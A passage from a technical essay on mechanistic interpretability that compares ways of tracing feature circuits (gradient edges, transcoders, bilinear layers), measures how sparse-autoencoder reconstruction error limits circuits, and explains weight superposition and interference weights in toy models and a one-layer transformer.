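| Edges to features already selected, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The correction removes some of the gradient's paths through the network and rescales others, and it makes the largest difference in all three models. Ordinary gradients evidently did poorly at identifying which features mattered. This may be less of a problem in convolutional networks, which don't have attention, since ordinary gradients performed well in Kwon and colleagues' ResNet-50 test.

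Faithfulness tests the choice of features more than the connections between them. To test the connections, the researchers removed a circuit's features in one layer and measured how much its features in later layers weakened. In ViT the drop was 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. So the connections carry information, but much of the drop also occurs in random circuits.

An edge computed from one image can still reveal a feature that affects how the model classifies other images. In images of freight cars, the circuit included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in the training data and can mislead the model. The researchers looked for misleading features like this in seven classes, using one image for each, and removed them from the model. A score for distinguishing images of the class from images with only the misleading feature rose from 0.854 to 0.904,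 while overall accuracy fell only from 0.849 to 0.848.

### Fitting a map between dictionaries

Instead of computing connections from the network, we can learn them from the two dictionaries' activations. Let f be the upstream activations and f′ the downstream ones. We look for a matrix M with few large entries that predicts one from the other:

$$\min_M\;\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f' - Mf\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{j,i}|M_{ji}|$$

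For a convolution, f would contain the upstream activations at every offset in the window. A single fitted map covers the bottlenecks, the pooling and all the gates, and the penalty keeps the number of connections small.

But the network's weights don't appear in this formula, so M depends on which features occur together. In the two-neuron example, if A and B never occur together, the best weights without a penalty are 0.5 and 0.5. If A alone, B alone, both and neither are equally common, the best weights fall to 1/6 each, assuming no constant term. The network is the same in both cases. The fit can also give a large weight to a feature that only occurs alongside the true cause. For example, grass might predict a cow feature well even if the network never uses grass to detect cows.

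A variant of this approach trains the dictionaries and their connections together, so that the features become easier to connect. The blog post *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* reports that the features and connections are often interpretable. However, its dictionaries sometimes missed the direction the network computes with because they had split it into several narrower features. The post builds on methods for transformers, and it's unclear how often this would happen in a convolutional network.

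### Transcoders

With a transcoder, we no longer have to track the gates of individual neurons, because we replace the layer that contains them. In language models this layer is usually an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinearity in between. Dunefsky and colleagues trained a wide, sparse network to predict the MLP's output from its input x:

$$z_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i\cdot x + a_i), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)\approx c + \sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i$$

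The formulas and training loss look like an SAE's, but the target is the layer's output instead of its input. The encoder direction $e_i$ therefore lies in the layer's input space, and the decoder direction $d_i$ lies in its output space.

Every transcoder feature has one ReLU, which acts on the feature as a whole. The direct contribution of feature i to a feature j in a later transcoder is therefore the product given earlier:

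$$z_i(x)\,(d_i\cdot e_j)$$

The first factor depends on the input, and the second is a fixed weight. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that this factorization works because the residual stream adds up the layers' outputs and a transcoder's output is linear in its active features. The formula covers only the direct path. If feature i also acts through a layer in between, that layer's transcoder features become additional nodes in the circuit.

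The fixed weight is exact for the transcoder, but the transcoder may work differently from the original layer. Suppose we train a transcoder on the layer in the two-neuron example, using data in which A and B never occur together. The transcoder could copy the two neurons, with features that compute ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), or it could learn ReLU(a) and ReLU(b), which contain no inhibition. Both solutions predict the layer perfectly on the training data, with one active feature at a time, but only the first is right when A and B appear together.

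*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), another survey, discusses this danger and describes a proposed remedy called Jacobian matching, which penalizes any difference between the transcoder's derivatives and those of the original layer. This would help in the example even if A and B never occurred together, because when only A is active, adding a little B lowers the real first neuron's output but doesn't change ReLU(a).

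Dunefsky and colleagues made their measurements in 2024 on small language models, with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They first compared 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from an SAE on the same layer's inputs, without knowing which method each feature came from. They judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable, and were unsure about 8 in each group. The difference is too small to favour either method, but the result suggests that transcoder features are not harder to understand.

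They also replaced an MLP's output with each method's approximation and measured how well the model still predicted text. For a given number of active features, transcoders did at least as well as SAEs in all three models. However, both methods used a learning rate tuned only on transcoders, so the comparison may be unfair to SAEs.

A better test of the weights was to work out what a feature responds to without seeing any text that activates it. Dunefsky and colleagues followed the strongest connections from a feature in GPT-2 small back to earlier features, which responded to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and confirmed this by looking at the texts that activated it most. The circuit combined fixed weights with activations on particular texts, so the evidence did not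 come from the weights alone.

Replacing the original layer with a transcoder, even with all its features, reduced performance on a task where GPT-2 small completes sentences like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. A few transcoder features recovered most of the model's performance, and with up to 23 features the transcoder did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th made performance drop sharply because that feature raised the scores of all years about equally.

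Ameisen and colleagues extended the approach by replacing the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of several later layers. Others have applied transcoders to models that process images, though so far these have been transformers. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes TopK transcoders for the MLPs of a vision transformer, trained on ImageNet photographs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces each MLP with a transcoder in a model that processes images and text, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tries the cross-layer version on vision transformers.

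Nobody seems to have published a transcoder for a convolutional layer. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the term "CNN-architecture transcoder", but for an SAE with a convolutional encoder. The encoder takes in a window of neighbouring positions and the decoder reconstructs the same layer's activations, so the SAE doesn't replace any of the steps between two layers.

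A true transcoder for an Inception module would need an encoder kernel $e_j[\delta]$ in place of a single encoder direction. It would take the activations of mixed4b, for example, and predict those of mixed4c. If another transcoder produced the activations of mixed4b, the weight between their features would be

$$V_{ij}[\delta] = e_j[\delta]\cdot d_i$$

This is again a small grid that we could read like the kernel between two neurons, and no gates would remain between the two features. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so each module's features would connect directly only to the next module's.

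If such a transcoder had 16 times as many features as mixed4c has neurons, a 5×5 encoder would contain about 105 million weights, roughly 200 times as many as the module it replaces. The transcoder would also have to imitate max pooling. A ReLU network can do this, since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), but taking the largest of nine values in each of 512 channels could require many features. It might be more practical to train a transcoder on the convolutional branches alone and treat the pooling branch separately.

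### Bilinear layers

We could also avoid ReLUs by training a network with bilinear layers, like the maze-playing network described earlier. A bilinear layer multiplies the outputs of two sets of weights. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) shows that we can write such a layer using only linear operations and a three-dimensional array of weights, although its output is not a linear function of its input. We can therefore read interactions between inputs directly from the weights.

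In the two-neuron example, a bilinear layer could compute 0.5 × (a − b)² instead of 0.5 × |a − b|. If each feature is either absent or present with strength 1, the results are identical. Multiplying out gives

$$0.5\,(a-b)^2 = 0.5\,a^2 + 0.5\,b^2 - ab$$

The first two terms show that either feature alone activates the downstream one, and the third shows that they cancel when they occur together. The virtual weights lacked this information, and we don't need any images to find it.

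For a bilinear convolution with filters U and V, the weight of a pair of upstream features i and k at offsets δ and δ′ is

$$T_j[i,\delta;\,k,\delta'] = \sum_o e_{j,o}\,\big(U_{\delta,o}\cdot d_i\big)\big(V_{\delta',o}\cdot d_k\big)$$

where o runs over the output channels. Multiplying each weight by the two features' activations and adding everything up gives what feature j reads, again apart from constants and reconstruction error. The price is the number of pairs. With 2,048 upstream features and a 5×5 window, a single downstream feature has about 1.3 billion of them. The decomposition into squared filters that Oozeer and colleagues applied to a probe would make this manageable if only a few filters were strong. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) reports such a structure in bilinear MLPs trained to classify images, but those layers were not convolutional.

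Replacing ReLUs with bilinear layers doesn't seem to hurt performance much, at least in simple games. Oozeer and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with ReLUs and a bilinear version of it on the easy settings of four games. The bilinear version performed as well as the ReLU version, and sometimes better. But it still contained max pooling, so a reading of its weights can be exact within a layer but still require an approximation between layers. This also doesn't help us read InceptionV1, because its weights were trained to work with ReLUs.

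## How much of the computation does reconstruction error leave out?

The formulas for virtual weights, gradient edges and bilinear layers leave out the reconstruction error, which is the part of each activation vector that the dictionary fails to rebuild. The next layer receives the whole vector, including the error, so a circuit that contains only features can omit much of what drives them. In language models, where most of the measurements come from, removing the errors has sometimes eliminated most of a model's performance on a task. Gorton doesn't report the size of the error for the InceptionV1 dictionaries, so we can work out how their errors would behave but not how large they are.

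### One edge can fail when the average is good

In the formula for what downstream feature j reads at position p, the error term is

$$r_j(p) = \sum_\delta e_j^{\top}W[\delta]\,\varepsilon(p+\delta)$$

This term is the network's convolution applied to the error vectors. A diagram of features can show the rest of the formula, except for a constant that comes from the biases of the convolution and the dictionary.

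Training keeps the error vectors short on average, but the training loss doesn't depend on which directions the next layer uses. Suppose the activation vector is (3, 1) and the dictionary reconstructs it as (3, 0). The reconstruction keeps 90% of the squared length (9 out of 10), but a neuron in the next layer that uses only the second coordinate loses its whole input.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured an extreme version of this in language models. In the middle layers of the ten models they studied, a few huge values put 70 to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so the overall score looks excellent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance in the other directions unexplained. If the dominant direction holds a share $w_1$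 of the variance, the unexplained fraction outside it is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the overall unexplained fraction, a factor of about 890 for Qwen.

In image models too, a high explained variance can hide large errors if one direction holds most of the variance. We don't know whether any layer of InceptionV1 has such a direction. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* uses explained variance as its main measure of quality and reports 0.9978 on test images. That score would still be possible if one direction held 99% of the layer's variance and the SAE reconstructed it perfectly but missed 22% of the variance in the other directions.

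### Errors over positions and layers

A 5×5 kernel adds up the errors from 25 positions. Suppose the error at each position changes the downstream feature's input by 0.1, up or down. The total change is typically about 0.1 × √25 = 0.5 if the signs are random, and 2.5 if they are all the same. The signs would tend to be the same if the dictionary had no feature for a texture that fills the window, because the same component would then be missing at every position.

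The effect of the errors also depends on the signs of the kernel's weights. A high-low frequency detector adds its inputs on one side and subtracts them on the other, so an error that is constant across the window cancels. A detector for a uniform texture, with positive weights everywhere, would add up all 25 errors.

If we apply each layer's dictionary to the network's real activations, reconstruction errors don't build up across layers, but the unexplained share of the influence still grows with each layer we trace back. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, then going back five modules, from mixed4d to mixed3a, we could trace only about 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the influence to features in mixed3a.

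Two scores that Ameisen and colleagues used for language models show the same pattern. The completeness score is roughly the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features or input tokens rather than errors, with important nodes weighted more. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence that we can trace all the way from the input tokens to the output. On one prompt, ordinary transcoders and cross-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores, 0.78 and 0.80, but their replacement scores were 0.37 and 0.61.

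The likely reason is that cross-layer transcoders give shorter paths. On another prompt, the average path had 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. Raising the completeness score to the power of the average path length gives about 0.40 and 0.60, close to the replacement scores. Because the prompts differ, some of this agreement may be luck. In InceptionV1, features can't skip modules, so a path would have to go through every module between its ends.

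Errors build up if we replace the activations with their reconstructions and let the network continue, because the first dictionary's errors change the input to the second. Ameisen and colleagues' largest dictionary for their 18-layer model had an average normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. With all the MLPs replaced, the most likely next token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. This was a demanding test, since they had left out prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident.

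Even with the errors added back so that its outputs matched the real model's exactly, the replacement model responded differently to changes. The effects of altering a feature, measured one layer later, had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with those in the real model. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries didn't reduce them.

### Error nodes

We can include the error in the graph as a node. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) does this for Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each feature and each error vector becomes a node at each word. With the errors included, the model's output doesn't change.

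To find the important nodes, they compared pairs of texts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each node, they used gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if the node took its value from the second text. They kept the nodes and edges with large effects. Plain gradients underestimated the effects in early layers, so they averaged gradients at ten points between the two values.

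The errors made up 1 to 15% of the variance, but removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely damaged the model and limited how well any circuit could perform. Removing those from the attention and MLP outputs did less harm. Marks and colleagues don't give a single figure for the error nodes' share of the effect, but they noticed that it was generally smaller with better SAEs. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes could account for most of the model's performance on verb agreement. That count makes the circuits look simpler than they are, because each error node contains a whole vector of unexplained numbers.

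For InceptionV1, an SAE on the residual stream is probably a closer comparison than one on an MLP's output, because a dictionary on the whole of mixed4b covers everything that mixed4c receives. When an SAE covers only an MLP's output, the rest of the residual stream still reaches later layers unchanged.

A later blog post, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, reports results for a larger model, Gemma-2 2B, on the task of choosing the right verb after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages, in all but the last two layers, reduced faithfulness, which is 1 for the full model, to 0.13. Restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values then raised it to between 0.75 and 0.85, with the errors still replaced by their averages.

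So in this case, much of the errors' effect passed through features that the dictionaries had found. A circuit made only of features could have included those 25 features while leaving out much of what activated them. The same could happen in a convolutional network if we find the right curve features in mixed3b but the dictionary for mixed3a misses part of their input.

Without the errors, later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training, which alone could explain the drop. But in the post's experiments, replacing the errors with those from the contrasting sentence pushed the model towards that sentence's verb, which suggests that the errors contain information about the sentence. Both explanations could be partly right.

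Ge and colleagues, by contrast, remove the SAE errors from their linear computation graphs for GPT-2 small before they isolate a circuit, because nobody can interpret the errors. With transcoders in place of the MLPs and the attention strengths held fixed, every connection in the full graph is linear for a given text. They prove that the activation of an active node is the sum of the contributions from all leaf nodes (nodes with no input). Some leaves are interpretable, such as features of the input words, and the rest are SAE errors. Adding up the contributions from the error leaves would therefore give the exact amount that the dictionaries leave unexplained. Removing these leaves makes the graph easier to read, but we then have to compare its total with the original activation to find out how much is missing.

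Averages can also hide the cases where error nodes matter most. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model processed a request for malware that the user had disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. They couldn't tell what had activated the refusal features, because nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes. They suspect the dictionary did badly because the text was so unusual. The artificial curves used to test curve detectors are also unlike ImageNet photographs, so we should measure the error on those curves separately.

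Part of the error probably consists of features that the dictionary hasn't learned. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error of language-model SAEs into a part that a linear map can predict from the activation vector and a part it can't. According to the abstract of the published version, about half of the error vector is predictable, and larger and smaller SAEs mostly have difficulty reconstructing the same texts. The paper suggests that the SAE itself may introduce some of the unpredictable part. A larger dictionary may therefore not remove all of the error, and the paper's fitted trend implies that some of the predictable part would remain even in very large SAEs.

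An error node in the early layers of InceptionV1 might be easier to interpret than one in a language model. The error vector has one number per neuron, and researchers have already named many of those neurons. We can split the error term into a contribution from each neuron at each offset:

$$\sum_\delta e_j^{\top}W[\delta]\,\varepsilon(p+\delta)=\sum_\delta\sum_c \big(e_j^{\top}W[\delta]\big)_c\;\varepsilon_c(p+\delta)$$

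For example, if most of it came from a few line detectors along an arc, we would have a good idea of what the dictionary had missed. The node would remain unexplained if hundreds of neurons each contributed a little.

### Errors in the dictionary itself

A dictionary can rebuild the activations well and still contain the wrong features. Gorton's clearest example is neuron 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations. The dictionary splits it mainly into three features: one for each curve and a third that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more dictionaries with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the third feature's maximum activation fell, while the maximum activations of the two single-curve features increased.

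This supports Gorton's suspicion. If the double-curve feature represented two curves that often occur together, a higher penalty should favour it, because one feature of length 1 can encode the pair with a smaller total activation than two features can. But the test covers only one neuron and three settings.

The training setting therefore changes the circuit even though the network stays the same. A curve feature in the previous layer could connect to three features derived from neuron 359 with the lower penalty, but perhaps only two with a high enough one. The weights also change, because every virtual weight depends on the feature directions. If the double-curve direction is roughly a mixture of the two single-curve directions, its outgoing kernels are roughly mixtures of theirs. Someone who found such a kernel might conclude that the next layer detects pairs of curves.

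Repeating the training with a different random start can change the nodes. Across the language models that Delisle and Tan tested, roughly half of the features had a close match in a second run. In models with a strongly dominant direction, the features that seemed most important were even less stable, and on average 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

This appears to happen because TopK SAEs can rebuild the dominant direction from many different sets of features. Each feature in a set also points partly in other directions, and these extra parts cancel when the whole set is active. Removing one feature upsets the cancellation and damages the model, so the feature looks important. In four models, Delisle and Tan separated the effect of removing a feature's part along the dominant direction from the effect of removing its extra part. Removing only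 the extra part reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage.

This could be a problem when we test a circuit by removing features. Bozoukov uses TopK dictionaries, while Gorton's use a penalty on activation size, which largely prevented the problem in Delisle and Tan's tests. Another remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

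A penalty on activation size makes the activations too small. Suppose a vector contains one feature of true strength g, with a decoder direction of length 1. Training then chooses the activation f that minimises $(g-f)^2+\lambda f$, which is $f=g-\lambda/2$, or zero if g is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets an activation of 0.9, and one of strength 0.1 gets 0. Ge and colleagues partly corrected for this by retraining the decoder and a scaling factor for each feature without the penalty.

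Gorton sampled positions with probability proportional to the size of their activations, which puts weak activations at a further disadvantage. A vector ten times as long as another is ten times as likely to enter the training data, and the same percentage error in it adds 100 times as much to the squared error. It therefore counts about 1,000 times as much in training. But some weak signals matter to a circuit. For instance, if the dictionary leaves out the weak echoes in mixed3a, the inhibitory weights that should cancel them will seem to have no purpose.

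Dead features, which never activate, cause the opposite problem. They still have encoder and decoder directions, so the formula gives them virtual weights, some of which may be large. In the SAEs of Marks and colleagues, only 12 to 45% of the features were active at least once in a batch of 512 tokens, although many of the others may have been rare rather than dead. If 40% of the features were alive in each of two dictionaries, only 16% of the feature pairs between them could matter. We should therefore count activations over a large set of images and remove the dead features before ranking weights.

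### What a circuit report should give

A report on a feature circuit should give the variance explained for every layer, both in total and without the largest principal component (the direction with the most variance). It should measure this at positions sampled evenly across the image, and on the kind of images the circuit is about. The kind of data can considerably affect the variance explained. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained for one domain explained about 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose SAEs for the same language models.

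The report should also give the network's accuracy when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, since explained variance poorly predicts how much the errors hurt performance. In Pythia-70M, the SAE for one MLP explained 85% of the variance, and inserting its reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.06. For the next MLP, the SAE explained 99%, yet the loss rose by 0.11.

Researchers often express this damage relative to the damage from setting the layer to zero, which is so destructive that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. One of the residual-stream SAEs recovered 94% of the loss by this measure, but the loss still rose by 0.55, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next word fell by about 42%. For InceptionV1, it would be clearer to report the original accuracy alongside the accuracy with one reconstruction inserted and the accuracy with all the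 circuit's reconstructions inserted at once.

Neither figure applies to a particular edge, so the report also needs the share of each downstream feature's input that the drawn edges account for. Let D be the set of drawn connections. A suitable measure is

$$s_j(p)=\frac{\sum_{(i,\delta)\in D}\big|V_{ij}[\delta]\,f_i(p+\delta)\big|}{\sum_{i,\delta}\big|V_{ij}[\delta]\,f_i(p+\delta)\big|+\sum_\delta\big|e_j^{\top}W[\delta]\,\varepsilon(p+\delta)\big|}$$

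with gradient edges in place of V, and the same open gates applied to the error, if there are ReLUs in between. The absolute values are necessary because positive and negative inputs can cancel. In GPT-2 small, Ge and colleagues found that a single feature contributed 314% of another feature's activation at one word, with negative inputs making up the difference. Without absolute values, a diagram could appear to explain 100% of the input while omitting two large effects of opposite sign.

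Smaller diagrams usually have lower coverage. For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues reduced a graph to 236 nodes with a completeness score of 0.87, counting the removed nodes as errors. The score fell to 0.70 at 55 nodes and 0.58 at 27. Bozoukov's animal circuit has only six features and no reported completeness score, so we can't tell how much of the features' input it explains.

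## Why do unrelated features end up with large weights between them?

Even if a dictionary rebuilt every activation vector of mixed3a exactly and each of its features had one clear meaning, many virtual weights would still connect unrelated features, and some of these weights would be large. The cause is the same as for the forced third kernel in the two-channel example. The 2,048 features of an eightfold dictionary all reach the next layer through only 256 channels.

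### Weight superposition

Olah described this problem in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) and called it weight superposition. Imagine a larger network in which every feature has its own neuron, and let $w^*_{ij}$ be the weight it would have from upstream feature i to downstream feature j. These are the ideal weights. The actual network has to fit them into fewer channels. If the upstream features have directions $d_i$ and the downstream features have directions $e_j$, all of length 1, the simplest way is to add up one small matrix for each connection:

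$$W \approx \sum_{i,j} w^*_{ij}\; e_j\, d_i^{\top}$$

If we now calculate the virtual weight from feature k to feature l, we get

$$V_{kl} = e_l^{\top} W d_k = \sum_{i,j} w^*_{ij}\,(d_i\cdot d_k)(e_j\cdot e_l)$$

The term with i = k and j = l is the ideal weight. Every other term comes from another connection, scaled by how much the features at its two ends overlap with k and l. Suppose a wheel feature has an ideal weight of 1 to a car feature, and a flower feature has an ideal weight of 0 to it. If the flower direction overlaps with the wheel direction by 0.3, the virtual weight from the flower feature to the car feature is 0.3.

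These unwanted contributions can add up to a large weight. In 256 dimensions, 2,048 directions of length 1 have a typical (root-mean-square) overlap of at least about 0.06, however we arrange them. Suppose the car feature has 20 ideal inputs, each with a weight of 1. An unrelated feature overlaps a little with all 20, and if the signs are random, its weight to the car feature will typically be about 0.06 × √20, or 0.27. There are about 2,000 unrelated features, and if their weights follow a bell curve, the largest will be about 0.9. A list of the car feature's strongest inputs would then mix real connections with accidental ones.

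The sum is only an approximation of how networks store connections. In their 2025 note on interference weights, Olah and colleagues describe two features that point in opposite directions along one dimension, both of which the network must multiply by 2. A single weight of 2 is enough for both, but the formula would add the two connections and give a weight of 4. They suspect that in some cases the combined weight is closer to the maximum of the ideal weights than to their sum. This makes it harder to recover the ideal weights from the network's weights.

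### Two definitions and two toy models

Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. Under the first definition, it is the difference between the network's virtual weights and the ideal weights. Under the second, a virtual weight is real if setting it to zero raises the loss, and an interference weight if the loss falls or stays the same.

The definitions can disagree. If an ideal weight is 1 and the virtual weight is 0.7, the first definition counts the missing 0.3 as interference. Under the second, the whole weight is real, because the network does worse without it. The second definition is easier to apply to a trained network, since we don't know the ideal weights, but the result depends on the data we use to measure the loss. An interference weight still carries a signal whenever its upstream feature is active. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that these weights help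 cause adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail. A weight that does nothing on ordinary photographs could therefore matter on an adversarial image.

Their first toy model has 100 features, each active 2% of the time. The network compresses them into 20 dimensions and then has to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The virtual weights are the entries of $W^{\top}W$. Ideally, each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to the other 99, but this is impossible because the 100 features share only 20 dimensions. If every feature has a weight of 1 to itself, the other 9,900 weights must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2.

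Olah and colleagues trained this network twice from different random starts. The real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the two runs.

In this model, a weight's size is a good guide to whether it is real, but it is less reliable in the language model of Bricken and colleagues, where one feature for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) had real and apparent interference weights of similar sizes. Olah and colleagues therefore built a second toy model, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. It has to compute ReLU(Ax − 0.1), where A contains 8 blocks of 16 features and about 10% of the entries within each block are nonzero, so roughly 205 of the 16,384 virtual weights are real connections. Their ideal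 strengths range from 0 to 1, and the weaker ones are similar in size to the stronger interference weights.

Olah and colleagues had to tune the second model, and they could not keep all the behaviour they wanted when they trained it to convergence. They also ask readers to treat the whole note as preliminary. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the model's behaviour consistently across training settings in *Matryoshka attribution*, but only after freezing the weights that compress the features.

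### A one-layer transformer

A toy model shows that interference weights can exist, but its designers chose the features and the task. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Turner, Wu and Batson, identifies them in a transformer trained on ordinary text and code. This is the one-layer model whose 2.9 million parameters expand to about 331 million virtual weights. All its signals pass through a residual stream with 256 dimensions. Turner and colleagues got the virtual weights by replacing the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplying the matrices along each path. Since the transformer has no normalisation, these products are the same for every input, and the rewritten model exactly matches the original once they add back the transcoder's error.

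In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to an output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The attention path gives its highest score to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The model still predicts "E" because every path gives it a fairly high score, which makes its total the highest.

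To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues measured both effectiveness, the estimated effect on the output probabilities, and helpfulness. For a weight w that connects directly to output token j, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where s is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token j. The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero if the model already considers the token very unlikely. For example, take a weight of 2 to a token with probability 0.00001 and a weight of 1 to a token with probability 0.3. With the same source activation, the smaller weight is about 5,000 times as effective.

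A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when we remove the weight. For a direct connection to token j, removing the weight changes the loss at one position by

$$\Delta\ell = \log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,[\,j \text{ is the correct token}\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Since "utions" is never correct after "IN", only the first term remains, and for a positive weight it is always negative. Removing the weight would lower the loss every time "IN" appears, though usually by a tiny amount.

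Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. The weight to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the top ones. But Turner and colleagues found other features whose largest raw weights are useful. A feature for Chinese text has its largest positive weights to Chinese punctuation and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppress pieces of words in the Latin alphabet. Ranking this feature's weights by effectiveness hardly changes the list.

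A feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking the weights by effectiveness instead of size moves these tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain high on it.

Another feature fires on line breaks in code, and its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Despite their size, these weights matter little because the position signal that arrives through attention cancels them almost exactly. The useful weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which stop the feature from firing in the wrong place.

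Turner and colleagues then measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across the range of effectiveness. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each group of connections the most effective one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful weight. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

The table shows how the loss, measured in nats (units based on natural logarithms), changed when Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first.

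| Weights removed | Rise in loss (nats) | Weights left | Multiple of the original parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million | 63 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 99 million | 34 |
| 85% | 0.07 | 50 million | 17 |

Removing 99% of the weights, which leaves about as many as the original model has parameters, severely damaged the model. So the model is still dense when written in terms of these features. Even after removing 85% of the weights, someone would have to read the remaining 50 million to understand a one-layer model.

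A better ranking probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, but Turner and colleagues estimate that only 2.43% of all the weights, about 8 million, would account for 90% of the total benefit, and 13.6%, about 45 million, would account for 99%. These estimates come from removing one weight at a time, so they could be wrong for weights that depend on each other. Turner and colleagues suspect that the features are the wrong units. Grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for example, might replace many separate weights with one rule.

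### Filtering out interference

The easiest remedy is to use co-activation measures to rank weights by their average effect on data instead of their raw size. Olah and colleagues tested such rankings on the second toy model, and the results looked much more promising when they scored the rankings by the total benefit of the weights found instead of the number found. That scoring is reasonable for circuit work, where missing a weak connection matters less than missing a strong one.

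We can also learn the ranking. In the method of Arora and colleagues, each training step picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring weights, and adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. This tests weights in combination, whereas the loss definition removes them one at a time. On their copy of the second toy model, the learned ranking did far better than the rankings that take less compute. It also ordered the interference weights by how harmful they were, so removing the worst ones brought the loss below that of the full model. But the network has only 16,384 virtual weights, fewer than one feature in mixed3b receives from mixed3a.

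Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to interpret transcoder features without a dataset. Their method keeps a connection between features only if its weight is at least 3 standard deviations from the average. For input tokens, the threshold is 4 or 4.5 standard deviations, depending on the model. The method then runs the model on each candidate token alone and discards the token if the feature doesn't fire.

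In their examples from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with 26 layers, some of the large weights make sense and others don't. One feature in layer 20 fires on the word "all". Two of its strongest connections come from features in layers 16 and 18, and both also appear in a circuit traced on the prompt "The team completed all". The layer 18 feature is easy to understand because its largest token weights are to "All", "all" and "ALL". But the tokens with the largest direct weights to the layer 20 feature are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", and none of them activates it. Similarly, a feature for plant-eating insects has a strong connection from a feature for lists of frequently asked questions.

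Testing tokens on their own can also lead us to reject a sensible connection. A feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted" connects strongly to a feature that fires on code for the plotting library matplotlib. Those words alone don't activate the matplotlib feature, perhaps because it also needs the surrounding code. Golimblevskaia and colleagues conclude that we can't tell from the weights whether this connection is meaningful. They chose these examples as case studies, so we can't use them to estimate how many outliers are real.

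Other methods try to prevent the problem during training. Sparsely connected transcoders learn both their features and a mask that sets most virtual weights to zero, so each feature depends on only a limited set of earlier ones. In an early experiment on Pythia-70M, reconstruction error fell as the number of allowed connections rose. But the experimenter doubted that the roughly 100 connections per feature were much more informative than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, and many of the features never activated.

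A sparse diagram can also be wrong. Turner and colleagues discuss a related method that trains the language model itself with mostly zero weights and then prunes it to find circuits. When Jacob Drori repeated that work, the circuits were small and interpretable, but some did not match how the model computed its answers.

Parameter decomposition avoids virtual weights between dictionary features by splitting the network's own weights into components. It recovers the correct mechanisms in small artificial networks, including some with superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has yet tested whether it can separate real connections from a known amount of interference. The method also assumes that mechanisms add up linearly in the weights, an assumption that fails in the example of two features sharing one dimension.

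### Interference in a convolution kernel

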